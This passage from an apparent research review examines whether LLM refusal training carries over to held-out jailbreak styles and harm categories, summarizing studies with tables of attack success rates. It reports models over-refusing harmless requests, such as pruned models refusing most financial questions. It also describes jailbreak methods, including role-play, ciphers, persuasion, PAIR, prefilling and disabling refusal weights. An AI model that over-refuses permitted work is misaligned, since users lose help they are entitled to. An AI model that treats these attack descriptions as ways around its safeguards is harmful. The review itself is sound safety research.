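| Role-play | 30% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Encoded | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Column average | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | |

In grid A the topic makes no difference. In grid B, role-play is twice as effective for weapons as for fraud, and encoding works only for fraud. The averages alone would not show which grid a model had.

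*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a real case of this kind in how scaffolds, the software built around a model, affect safety scores on different benchmarks. In about 60,000 scored answers, the interaction between scaffold and benchmark accounted for 1.5% of the variation, roughly 3.2 times as much as the scaffold's average effect. A scaffold's average effect on safety was therefore a poor guide to its effect on a particular benchmark.

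Averaging over attacks can also make an interaction appear where there is none if effects are measured in log-odds. Even if each attack shifted the log-odds by the same amount for every hazard, the shift calculated from average rates could differ between hazards. This can't happen with percentage points, because if each attack added the same number of points for every hazard, the average attack would too. The unequal changes in the MLCommons table are therefore evidence against a constant effect in percentage points, apart from sampling and judging errors.

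Suppose one attack in five raises the log-odds by 6, the other four lower them by 6, and each attack has exactly the same effect for every topic, so the additive model holds perfectly. A topic with a plain rate of 1.56% would average 17.3% under attack, and a topic with a plain rate of 20.31% would average 19.9%. The changes in log-odds calculated from these averages would be +2.6 and about zero, very close to the published figures for Violent Crimes and Sexual Content.

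Effects that large are extreme, and no attack category in the MLCommons results succeeds or fails almost every time across all eight models. But the published rates also average over models, and an attack can work on one model and fail on another. In Goel and colleagues' tests using images with text, one tactic always worked against one model and never against another. The averages for the eleven hazards therefore can't show that style and topic interact in log-odds, the scale the additive model uses.

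Even a real interaction in this table might not affect every prediction, because the table compares plain requests with the average attack and doesn't show how attacks differ from each other. The gap in log-odds between role-play and encoding might be the same for every topic, while the gap between plain requests and either attack varies. A researcher could then predict results for role-played weapons requests accurately from encoded ones, but not from plain ones.

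### Published grids of styles and topics

Some studies report success rates for each combination of attack style and harm topic. In *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sent 1,525 harmful questions to 13 models using ten attack strategies, and drew a heatmap of success rates for the ten strategies and twelve types of harm. They mostly discuss how each strategy did across all types of harm. Cipher attacks and attacks that put examples of harmful answers in the prompt did badly for every type, while automatically refined attacks did fairly well throughout. Separate effects of style and topic, with no interaction, would also produce this pattern. But the two weak strategies succeeded only 1.20% and 0.60% of the time on average, so differences between topics would be hard to see on a heatmap of percentages.

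The averages by type of harm in that study resemble the MLCommons results. Attacks raised the success rate for hate speech from 7.23% to 12.82% and lowered it for adult content from 38.62% to 20.74%. Across all types, attacks succeeded less often on average than plain requests (16.75% against 19.94%). The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the rates themselves are out of date.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) published a heatmap of ten risks by twelve attack styles in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They made it with Rainbow Teaming while collecting prompts to train a small model to reason about safety before it answers. The heatmap is a poor measure of interaction because the Rainbow Teaming search keeps only the best prompt for each cell. A dark cell may mean that the model is weak there or that the search happened to find a good prompt. Kim and colleagues repeated the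 search until they had 800 training prompts and did not hold out any cells.

Tests with human attackers have a different drawback, since people choose their own methods. In the red-teaming exercise behind *Guarding the Guardrails*, 51% of the attack dialogues used impersonation or fiction. Success rates for the attack families ranged from 9.4% for encoding to 17.2% for poisoning attacks, but a family's average could be low because people used it on harder tasks. A regression can adjust for task difficulty. The regressions in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* and *Same Model, Different Weakness* left out the interaction between style and topic, but researchers could estimate it from the same data if there are enough prompts for each combination of style and topic.

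### Unknown training cells

Even a full table of cells, scored by a perfect judge, would not show how a model handles combinations missing from its training. Outsiders can download the weights of the eight MLCommons models, but the benchmark doesn't record which styles and topics their developers paired in refusal training. If one of the models answered 40% of role-played weapons requests, far more than the additive model predicts, its developer might have left that cell out of training, or might have included it and found the problem hard to fix.

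The interaction in the table could be a product of the training data. Developers may have trained their models on many plain requests about violence and far fewer disguised ones. The models would then give very few unsafe responses to plain requests and many more to disguised ones, even if stories about violence were no harder to refuse than stories about other topics. A low rate of unsafe responses in a cell is also ambiguous, because the developer may have trained the model on that exact combination. Researchers have to choose the training cells themselves to find out how refusal training affects a combination that was left out.

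## What happens when a whole attack family is held out?

When refusal training leaves out an attack family, models usually give harmful answers to attacks from that family far more often than to the kinds of request the training included. The gap depends heavily on the training method, and some methods nearly close it without any examples from the family.

### Refusal training on direct requests

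Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment, in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which lack Meta's refusal training, so they knew exactly which refusals the models had learned. They fine-tuned both models on direct harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The smaller of the two training sets had 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests, and the larger had 5,000 harmful and 30,000 ordinary requests.

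They tested the models on new direct requests and on four attack types absent from training. The attacks were jailbreak prompts that users shared online (including role-play), prompts that tell the model to converse in a cipher, requests reworded as questions about the past, and requests rewritten to be persuasive. The table gives the unsafe-response rates.

| Test prompts | 8B, small set | 8B, large set | 70B, small set | 70B, large set |
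|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (familiar) | 7.5% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| Shared jailbreak prompts | 31.5% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |

The large set made both models better at refusing direct requests. On the unfamiliar attacks, it lowered the rate in four of the eight comparisons and raised it in the other four. Training on more direct requests evidently did not teach the models much about the other attack styles. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, though, because harmful requests made up 24% of the small set and 14% of the large one.

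This is a severe version of the attack-family holdout. Training left out every attack family, so the models never had to refuse a disguised request. A model that had learned to refuse encoded requests might do better on role-play than these models did.

### What repeated sampling revealed

For these results, the models chose the most likely next word at every step. Wang and colleagues then sampled many answers to each prompt and counted an attack as successful only if every answer was unsafe. With 64 answers per prompt from the 8B model trained on the large set, the success rate fell from 45.5% to 5.0% for shared jailbreak prompts, from 58.0% to 16.5% for ciphers, from 50.0% to 20.0% for the past tense and from 92.0% to 32.0% for persuasion. They conclude that the model has enough safety knowledge to handle unfamiliar attacks, but that refusal training does not reliably get the model to use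 it.

The test is generous to the model. If it had a 5% chance of refusing each time, independently of its other answers, at least one refusal would turn up among 64 answers for

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

of prompts. A model that refused 5% of all prompts at random, harmful or not, would get the same score with no knowledge of harm at all. Drawing 64 answers to harmless prompts in the same styles would help to rule this out. As it stands, the result shows that the model can still produce a refusal to most of these prompts, but not that it does so because it recognizes the harm.

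Wang and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence, based on an inequality from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how models trained on one kind of data perform on another:

ε(test) ≤ ε(train) + *d* + λ.

Here ε is the error rate, in this case the rate of unsafe responses, *d* is the distance between the training and test prompts in the model's internal activations, and λ is an error that no amount of training can remove. Training on more direct requests can reduce ε(train) but need not reduce *d*. When Wang and colleagues plotted the activations, direct harmful requests formed a group clearly separate from ordinary requests, while the unfamiliar attacks lay away from that group and overlapped with the ordinary requests. This fits the idea that refusal training taught the model a superficial way of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But the inequality sets only an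 upper limit on the error, so a large *d* allows for failures but doesn't prove that the distance causes them.

### Training the model to reason first

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, changes the answers in the training data but not the requests. GPT-4o receives each harmful request with guidelines to reason step by step, check its progress, score its reasoning for safety and base the final answer on the score. Other models discard any response that ignores the guidelines or fails to refuse. The remaining responses become training data, without the guidelines in the prompt, so that the trained model learns to reason this way without being told to.

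With the large set, the average unsafe-response rate on the four unfamiliar attacks was 16% for the 8B model and 15% for the 70B model, compared with 61% and 69% after ordinary refusal training on the same requests. Shared jailbreak prompts succeeded 4% of the time, and ciphers never did. Persuasion still worked on 44% of prompts for the smaller model and 38% for the larger. The training requests were still all direct, so a model does not necessarily fail on an attack family that was missing from its training.

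A fifth attack, PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising the prompt, was harder to resist. It succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B reasoning model and 58% against the 70B one. Wang and colleagues noticed that most successful attempts invented a role or a scene, so they put a guideline about roles in front of each prompt. PAIR's success rate then fell to 14% and 4% against the reasoning models, but it stayed at 96% against the ordinary 8B model and fell only from 94% to 84% against the ordinary 70B model. The reasoning models made better use of the guideline, but someone had to study the attack to write it, so the results with the guideline no longer test the models on an unknown attack.

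The gains were smaller on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had Meta's refusal training. Reasoning lowered the rate for persuasion from 32% to 26%, while two methods that work on internal activations lowered it to 2% and 4%. Wang and colleagues tested helpfulness on coding, mathematics and tool use. None of these tasks resembles a harmless request in an attack style, so they would not show whether a model had become more likely to refuse unusual prompts in general.

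### Predicting whether an unseen attack will work

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) examined whether different attacks exploit the same weakness. They applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful prompts and recorded which attempts succeeded against five open-weight models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether the attempt would succeed.

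When training and test prompts came from the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% of the time for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and held each one out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out method was typically under 70%, few probes passed 80%, and many did worse than guessing. Only the probes for a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning transferred better. Every method used the same 300 requests, so unfamiliar harm topics cannot explain the drop.

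A score below chance means that the cues a probe had learned pointed the wrong way for the new method. This could happen if the probe had partly learned to recognize the methods themselves. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so knowing the method helps a good deal in predicting the outcome. That knowledge is useless for a method missing from the probe's training data, much as recognizing the source of a prompt did not help Fomin's classifiers on a held-out dataset. But the probes had learned more than how to recognize methods. When Kirch and colleagues shifted the models' activations in the direction a probe associated with success, the models complied more often with a separate set of plain harmful requests, and when they shifted them toward failure, the models complied less often.

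These results look worse than those of Hawkins and colleagues, whose classifier caught at least 92% of each held-out type of jailbreak. But that classifier only had to detect that a prompt was an attack, which can be easy even when the attack doesn't work.

The probe results are only indirect evidence about refusal training, because Kirch and colleagues did not train the language models to refuse anything in the holdout test. If a probe fails on a new method, the attacks probably do not share one simple pattern of activations that marks success. But refusal training changes the whole model, and it might still find a common feature that a small probe misses. Kirch and colleagues say that their results don't rule out universal features. A probe could also transfer perfectly to a new attack while the model kept complying with it, because the probe doesn't control the answer.

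### Safety examples in a matching style

A style can be missing from refusal training but common in the rest of a model's training. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *When Style Breaks Safety*, using styles that few people would think of as attacks, such as lists and poems. They removed the style wording from 2,134 harmful requests in existing benchmarks, leaving the harmful core. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often to the original wording than to the core alone.

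They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions in a single style. Harmful answers rose most for requests in that style. The effect also appeared when the researchers paraphrased the request for a list, so it did not depend on exact wording. It was much weaker for prompts that began with the same word, "create", but did not ask for a list.

Their defense, SafeStyle, adds 50 harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data and writes them in the same style as the rest of the data. The table shows the percentage-point change in the unsafe-response rate for requests in that style after training on 10,000 harmless examples.

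| Fine-tuning style | No safety examples | Safety examples in varied styles | Safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Refusals learned from other styles carried over well to lists and code but only partly to poems, news stories and legal documents. A few examples in the held-out style made up the difference in every case.

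The advantage hardly extended to other styles. Xiao and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on legal documents, the average change across all six styles was −1.5 points with matching safety examples and −0.9 with varied ones. The difference was also 0.6 points after fine-tuning on news stories. Each average includes the style that the matching examples used, so the benefit for the remaining styles may be even smaller.

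Harmless examples alone caused the rise in harmful answers. To hold out an attack family cleanly, a grid experiment should therefore leave out the harmless prompts across that family's whole row, just as it does for a single held-out cell.

### Adversarial training and unseen attacks

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by exposing it to them, but later attacks may not resemble the ones used in training. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this problem by disturbing the model's activations directly instead of using attack prompts. This method brought persuasion down to 2% in Wang and colleagues' comparison. *Steering Beyond the Support* proposes a related defense that simulates a jailbroken model's activations without knowledge of attack strategies.

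In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep the model's weights fixed and train adjustments that strengthen or weaken the output of about a fifth of its attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They trained on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, one type of automatically generated attack, and an equal number of harmless prompts, then tested on those three harmful types and six others. With 60 harmful and 60 harmless examples, OpenChat-3.5 went from rejecting 43% of harmful prompts to rejecting 97%. It still answered 97% of ordinary harmless prompts, and its refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful rose only from 4.0% to 7.6%.

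Five of the six unseen attacks, however, use the model's gradients to search for effective strings of text, as one of the training attacks does. Only PAIR comes from a clearly different family. OpenChat's rejection rate for PAIR rose from 30% to 92%, a little less than for the others. Obidov and colleagues also trained on plain requests alone, or on a single attack family, and the method worked about as well as with all three types. But the models they used could already refuse many attacks, so the method may mostly amplify refusals from earlier training. The results are therefore a less clear counterexample to the failures of ordinary refusal training than they seem.

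The same experiment shows how easily a model can pass this holdout just because it has largely stopped working. After ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights on the same 120 examples, OpenChat rejected 99.6% of harmful prompts, a better score than AttentionSwitch's, but it answered only 10.8% of ordinary harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 behaved similarly, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53% to 24%, about what guessing would get.

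The largest published effort is OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, in which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find attacks and used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. For testing, they held out the most successful half of one set of attacks, one dataset from each area of use, and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted every attack in a collection people wrote for a 2025 competition.

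The human-written attacks are probably the better test of unfamiliar styles. The others came from the same attacking model that supplied the training data, so a new coding task could still contain a familiar trick. But the competition took place before GPT-5.6 existed, so its entrants could not adapt their attacks to it. Most of this work also concerns prompt injection, which doesn't require the model to judge whether a topic is harmful. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, which are the attacks in the grid.

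### Two causes of failure

A model can fail on an unfamiliar attack style by not recognizing the harmful request inside it, or by recognizing the request and complying anyway. These failures correspond roughly to what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization and competing objectives. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) stresses the first, arguing that a model needs to recognize a risk in an unfamiliar form as well as learn the safety rules.

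In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found signs of both inside Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. The difference at the end of the request gives a direction that tracks harmfulness, and the difference just before the answer begins gives one that tracks refusal. They then measured both signals for prompts from three attacks that had succeeded.

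| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| The model is told to play a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Another language model rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present |
| The request is disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The code disguise fits the first cause, and the persona attack fits the second. The rewritten requests don't fit either cause well, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present, so these signals are an imperfect guide to behavior. In the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals became strong while the model was writing its harmful answer, too late to stop it. Chua and colleagues used these findings to design a form of fine-tuning that links the two signals, which cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of almost five.

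Wang and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. When they trained a model to reason step by step but not to check or score its reasoning, the success rate of cipher attacks fell from 50.0% to 2.5%, while that of shared jailbreak prompts fell only from 31.5% to 30.0%. Adding the self-checks lowered the success rate of the jailbreak prompts to 11.0%, and requiring the answer to follow from the safety score lowered it to 4.5%. In one example, a model wrote that a request was harmful and then answered it in character. In another, the model gave its own reasoning the lowest possible safety score and still answered. Reasoning about the request seems to have been enough against the cipher, but against role-play the model also had to act on its recognition that the request was harmful.

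An attack-family holdout can't separate the two causes, because both end in the same harmful answer. Suppose a model recognizes the harm in a share *r* of role-played weapons requests, refuses a share *c* of those it recognizes, and never refuses otherwise. The unsafe-response rate is then

U = 1 − *r* × *c*.

A rate of 40% could mean that the model recognizes 60% of the requests and refuses all of those, or that it recognizes all of them and refuses 60%. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* selects training requests that the model refuses when plain and answers when wrapped. Selecting requests this way shows that the wrapping matters, but not whether it disrupts recognition or refusal.

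A combination holdout would show whether the model can learn the missing skill from other topics, because training would now include refusals of role-played fraud and self-harm requests. If the success rate of role-played weapons requests fell from 40% to 10%, and the model still answered harmless role-play, the fraud and self-harm examples would have supplied most of the missing skill. They might have taught the model to find a request in a story, or to keep refusing when told to stay in character. If the rate stayed at 40% while the model refused new role-played fraud requests and plain weapons requests, the problem would be the combination, rather than role-play or weapons requests in general.

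Even then, the model might be failing at either step. To find out which, a researcher could show it the same role-played request in a separate conversation and ask what the request is for and whether it is harmful. If the model complies with the request but judges it correctly when asked, that would suggest the failure is at the second step, although the question itself may prompt the model to look for harm it would have missed.

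## What happens when a whole harm category is held out?

Safety measures that target some kinds of harm often reduce harmful answers about other kinds too, but much of the evidence is indirect. One careful study of separate harm categories removes parts of finished models without training them to refuse. Two other studies train models, but neither holds out a whole category.

### Finding the weights behind one kind of harm

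In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights a model needs to write harmful answers. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They set a small selection of these weights to zero, which is called pruning, and measured what the model could no longer do. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all of which had already had safety training.

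To choose the weights, they first collected harmful responses to AdvBench requests from a jailbroken copy of each model. For a request and response *x*, the loss L(*x*) = −log p(response | request) is high when the model is unlikely to write that response. Each weight *w* then gets the score

I(*w*, *x*) = *w* × ∂L(*x*)/∂*w*,

averaged over all the examples. Setting *w* to zero changes it by −*w*, so the loss changes by roughly −I. A negative score therefore means that the harmful response becomes less likely without the weight.

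Many of these weights are also used for ordinary tasks, so the researchers calculated the absolute value of a similar score on harmless instructions and kept every weight that ranked high on it. This left about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights to prune, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

A refusal would hide whether the model could still write a harmful answer, so the researchers combined two attacks to stop it from refusing. One disables the weights behind refusal, and the other, prefilling, supplies the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. Pruning with examples from all of AdvBench lowered Llama's average score on five harm categories from 0.67 to 0.35. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

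### Prompts that belong to two categories

Orgad and colleagues then pruned with examples of one harm and tested on another. The five test categories, from the HEx-PHI benchmark, were malware, physical harm, hate speech, privacy violation and adult content.

Overlap between categories could spoil this test. A request for malware that steals personal data concerns both malware and privacy, so labeling it only as malware would leave a privacy request among the malware examples. The researchers therefore had a language model give each AdvBench prompt every category label that applied. To test transfer from malware to privacy, they pruned with prompts labeled malware but not privacy, after checking by hand that no privacy prompts remained. They also removed any malware prompts from the privacy test. They ran a comparison only if at least 50 examples were left for pruning, because pruning with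 fewer tended to damage the model's general abilities.

The model was pruned using examples from one harm category at a time, then tested for the percentage reduction in harmfulness in each category. The reductions were substantial for almost all pairs of pruning and test categories. Pruning the weights found from malware examples, for instance, also reduced harmfulness in hate speech, physical harm and adult content. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, while the weights for harmful categories had almost no overlap with those for trivia questions.

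A large percentage reduction can still leave a lot of harm. Even with examples from all of AdvBench, Llama fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, a 48% reduction. The filter also works on only two categories at a time. When the test category is privacy, the malware examples can still include prompts that involve fraud or physical harm, so a row of the matrix doesn't show the effect of malware alone.

A grid experiment needs the same care with labels. Suppose 100 training prompts involve privacy, but 40 of them have malware as their main label. Holding out the privacy column by main label removes 60 prompts and leaves 40 in training. Removing all 100 fixes this but creates a smaller problem, because the malware column then lacks a common kind of malware request.

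### Why shared weights don't settle the question

Pruning damages a model's ability to write harmful answers, whereas refusal training teaches it to decline. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights behind these two behaviors hardly overlap. The matrix shows that trained models use some of the same weights for different harms, but not that a model trained to refuse malware requests would learn to refuse hate speech.

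The shared machinery may be a product of safety training on many categories at once. The researchers pruned models from before and after such training, limiting the loss in accuracy on trivia questions to 0.05. Under prefilling, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in the released chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 47.5% in the base version. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B at different stages of training, with refusal disabled and the limit raised to 0.10. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after fine-tuning on example answers and by 94.1% after the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers.

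The chat models had presumably learned to refuse malware, hate speech and the other test categories together. That training could have concentrated the ability to produce harmful answers in a shared set of weights. A base model trained to refuse only fraud and self-harm requests might not develop such a set, so the success of pruning across categories is weak evidence about how that model would respond to weapons requests.

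### The effect on harmless requests

Pruning also affected harmless requests related to the harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ordinary questions about financial advice. Models learn to refuse some requests on this subject, such as those about insider trading.

| Model | Refusals before pruning | Refusals after | Apologies before | Apologies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
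| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 45.9% |

Llama mostly stopped answering, while the Qwen models began with an apology and then usually answered anyway. The pruned models also refused harmless tasks that mentioned a harmful request. When the researchers asked only for an explanation of why a request was harmful, Llama's refusal rate rose from 50% to 100% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 1% to 99%. Both models could still give a reasonable explanation if the researchers supplied its first few words.

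More refusals can't fully explain the drop in harmful answers, because the drop also appeared with refusal disabled. But grid experiments normally run with refusal enabled, so a model this cautious could pass a held-out fraud column just by refusing questions about money.

### Does the amount of training data explain the differences?

If a trained model answers harmfully more often in some categories than in others, the obvious explanation is that some categories had more training examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide a partial test in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, because they changed the training method but kept the examples the same.

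They used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which each example consists of a request, a safe response and an unsafe one. Training makes the safe response more probable relative to the unsafe one, measured against a reference copy of the model. Their version starts with the easier examples. It ranks them by

*m* = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻),

where ŷ is the model's own response before training, y⁺ is the safe response, y⁻ is the unsafe one, and cos measures how similar two responses are in meaning. A high *m* marks an easy example, because the model already answers in roughly the safe way. Training runs in three stages of increasing difficulty, with harder examples entering gradually within each stage. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference.

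On three benchmarks not used in training, the rate of harmful responses was 13.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary DPO, averaged over three model families. The success rate of five jailbreak attacks was 16.5 points lower. Each harm category's share of the training data was the same under both methods, so that share alone can't determine how often a model gives harmful answers.

A category's share of the training examples may still matter a great deal. The 13.6-point improvement is an average, and most of it could have come from categories with plenty of examples. Comparing categories within one trained model would not show whether share matters, since a category with few examples may get many harmful answers simply because it is hard. A researcher would have to vary one category's share and keep the rest of the training the same. A harm-category holdout is the extreme case, with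 the share set to zero.

Counting examples can also be misleading if their labels are wrong. Kumar and colleagues built their training data from two widely used collections. In one, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, and people had rejected them for being unhelpful. Thousands of such examples about weapons could fail to teach a model to refuse weapons requests, or could teach it to answer them.

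The researchers kept only the pairs that a judge model labeled correctly under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. That policy does not list privacy violations or financial advice, which HEx-PHI, one of the three test benchmarks, covers, so the filter may have removed many examples in these two categories without anyone deciding to hold them out.

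The models had also been through earlier safety training. Kumar and colleagues started from "abliterated" models, whose built-in refusals had already been removed, but the OLMo results suggest that some effects of safety training remain when refusal is disabled. In a harm-category holdout, an abliterated model could therefore keep some benefit from its developer's training on the missing category. Wang and colleagues used base models for their attack-family tests, which are a cleaner starting point.

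### Unfamiliar questions inside unfamiliar attacks

In an older experiment, *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied both the questions and the attacks. They studied unlearning, which trains a model to make harmful responses themselves unlikely, whereas ordinary refusal training only makes refusals more likely.

They trained the models on a random half of 200 harmful questions from HarmBench, all asked plainly, and mixed in 1,000 harmless conversations to preserve the models' general abilities. They then tested the models on both halves, asking the questions plainly and inside jailbreaks. The table shows the unsafe-response rates for Llama 3.1 8B. "Templates" are ten jailbreak prompts written by people, and PAIR is the attack in which another model keeps revising the prompt. The last column gives false refusals on XSTest.

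| Training | Plain, trained questions | Plain, new questions | Templates, trained questions | Templates, new questions | PAIR, trained questions | PAIR, new questions | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 20.0% | 25.0% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 80.0% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 16.0% | 17.0% | 56.0% | 54.3% | 66.0% | 69.0% | 4.4% |
| Circuit Breaker | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
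| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 29.6% |

Circuit Breaker is an unlearning method that changes the model's internal activations on harmful responses. Safe Unlearning lowers the probability of those responses and trains the model to refuse.

In each safety-training row, the results for trained and new questions are almost the same. After ordinary refusal training, the templates succeeded on 56.0% of the questions that the model had learned to refuse in plain form and on 54.3% of the others. The attack therefore caused most of the failures, as in Wang and colleagues' tests of unfamiliar attack styles, and new questions caused hardly any.

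The test on new questions inside jailbreaks is close to a double holdout, because neither the question nor the attack appeared in training. But Zhang and colleagues split the questions at random, not by harm category. If a category had ten of the 200 questions, the chance that all ten were in the test half would be less than one in a thousand. Nearly every sizable category must therefore have been in training, so in the grid this is an attack-family holdout with new questions. Despite the title, the experiment did not train a model only on theft and test it on bombs.

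Meta had also already trained Llama to refuse some requests. The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 are more informative here because Orgad and colleagues describe the model as having no explicit safety training. On new questions, Safe Unlearning cut the templates' success rate against Mistral from 74.2% to 1.7% and PAIR's from 73% to 26%. Ordinary refusal training helped Mistral more than it helped Llama, lowering the templates' rate to 27.3%, but PAIR still succeeded 65% of the time.

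Zhang and colleagues attribute the carry-over to similarities among harmful answers. Many begin with a similar eager opening, and some steps are useful for several crimes. In the original Llama model, the internal activations for harmful answers also formed a group separate from those for harmless ones. After Safe Unlearning, harmful answers to the new questions became extremely improbable, even though the model had never trained on them. Filtering prompts cannot remove this kind of overlap, because requests on unrelated topics can still have similar answers.

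A good result on a held-out category is weak evidence about attack styles that were also missing from training. A model trained on role-play with other topics may refuse role-played weapons requests but still answer a weapons request written in a code, if it never learned to refuse requests in that code. A result from a holdout with only plain requests would be even weaker evidence, as Llama's 17.0% on new plain questions and 54.3% inside templates show.

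### Which categories are likely to be easy or hard?

A model should learn to refuse requests in a held-out category more easily if its earlier training data already presented that category as harmful. Pretraining data contains many descriptions of murder and theft as crimes, and some of it may contain refusals. Orgad and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-14B refused or gave a warning in 48% of its responses to harmful requests, even with prefilling, compared with 19% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included examples of safe behavior. Because base models can differ this much, a researcher should measure how often each one refuses requests in the held-out category before training it.

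Categories whose answers have little in common with other harmful answers may be harder to protect when held out. The questions on which PAIR succeeded after unlearning were often open-ended, such as a request for a post arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy. Such a post has no ingredients or steps, so it has little in common with instructions for a crime. Training on other harms may therefore help less with discrimination than with weapons, at least with methods that target the answers.

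The hardest categories are probably those where what counts as harmful depends on the developer's policy. A request for help with a bomb looks dangerous under almost any policy, but whether a chatbot should recommend specific investments, write explicit fiction or repeat an unproven accusation depends partly on what its developer allows. In the MLCommons results, models gave unsafe answers to plain requests for sexual content far more often than to plain requests about violent crimes. Differences in training data could explain some of that gap, and so could the difficulty of guessing what a policy prohibits.

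More general caution doesn't solve the problem for these categories. The pruned Llama model refused 70.1% of ordinary financial questions, so it would probably also have refused many financial questions that a developer wanted to prohibit. Training examples of refused fraud requests don't indicate whether the developer also wants the model to refuse personal investment advice.

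## What is known about refusals on unseen combinations?

A direct test would leave one named pairing of attack style and harm topic out of refusal training, which is called a combination holdout. Three recent training studies come fairly close, but none left out such a pairing. Two use consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a disguised request as it would answer the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* applies it to jailbreaks, and Han and colleagues tested a later version. The third study, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), crosses languages with harmful requests.

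| Study | Training covered | New in the test | Nearest split in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* | Several kinds of jailbreak | The requests and some of the jailbreaks | A mixture of random split and attack-family holdout |
| Han and colleagues | Role-play and other invented scenarios | The requests | Random split |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, trained languages | Requests in 44 languages | The requests | Random split |
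| Neuwinger and colleagues, other languages | Requests in 44 languages | The requests and the languages | Attack-family holdout, with languages as styles |

None of these tests split the requests by harm topic, so the last column is based on the assumption that the main topics occur in both the training and test data.

### Treating a disguised request like the plain one

Consistency training relies on the fact that a model often refuses a request when someone asks plainly and complies when the same request comes inside a story. The plain refusal can then serve as the training answer for the disguised version. In the notation of the grid, the aim is

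U(*s*, *t*) = U(plain, *t*)

for every style *s* and topic *t*. If a model learned this from role-played fraud and self-harm requests, it would treat role-played weapons requests like plain ones without having trained on them. In the earlier example, where the model answered 1% of plain weapons requests, the expected rate for role-played ones would be 1% instead of 5.2%.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* compares two ways of doing this. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the plain request, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give that same answer to the disguised one. Activation consistency training (ACT) ignores the answers and works on the model's internal activations. It minimizes the average of

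‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²,

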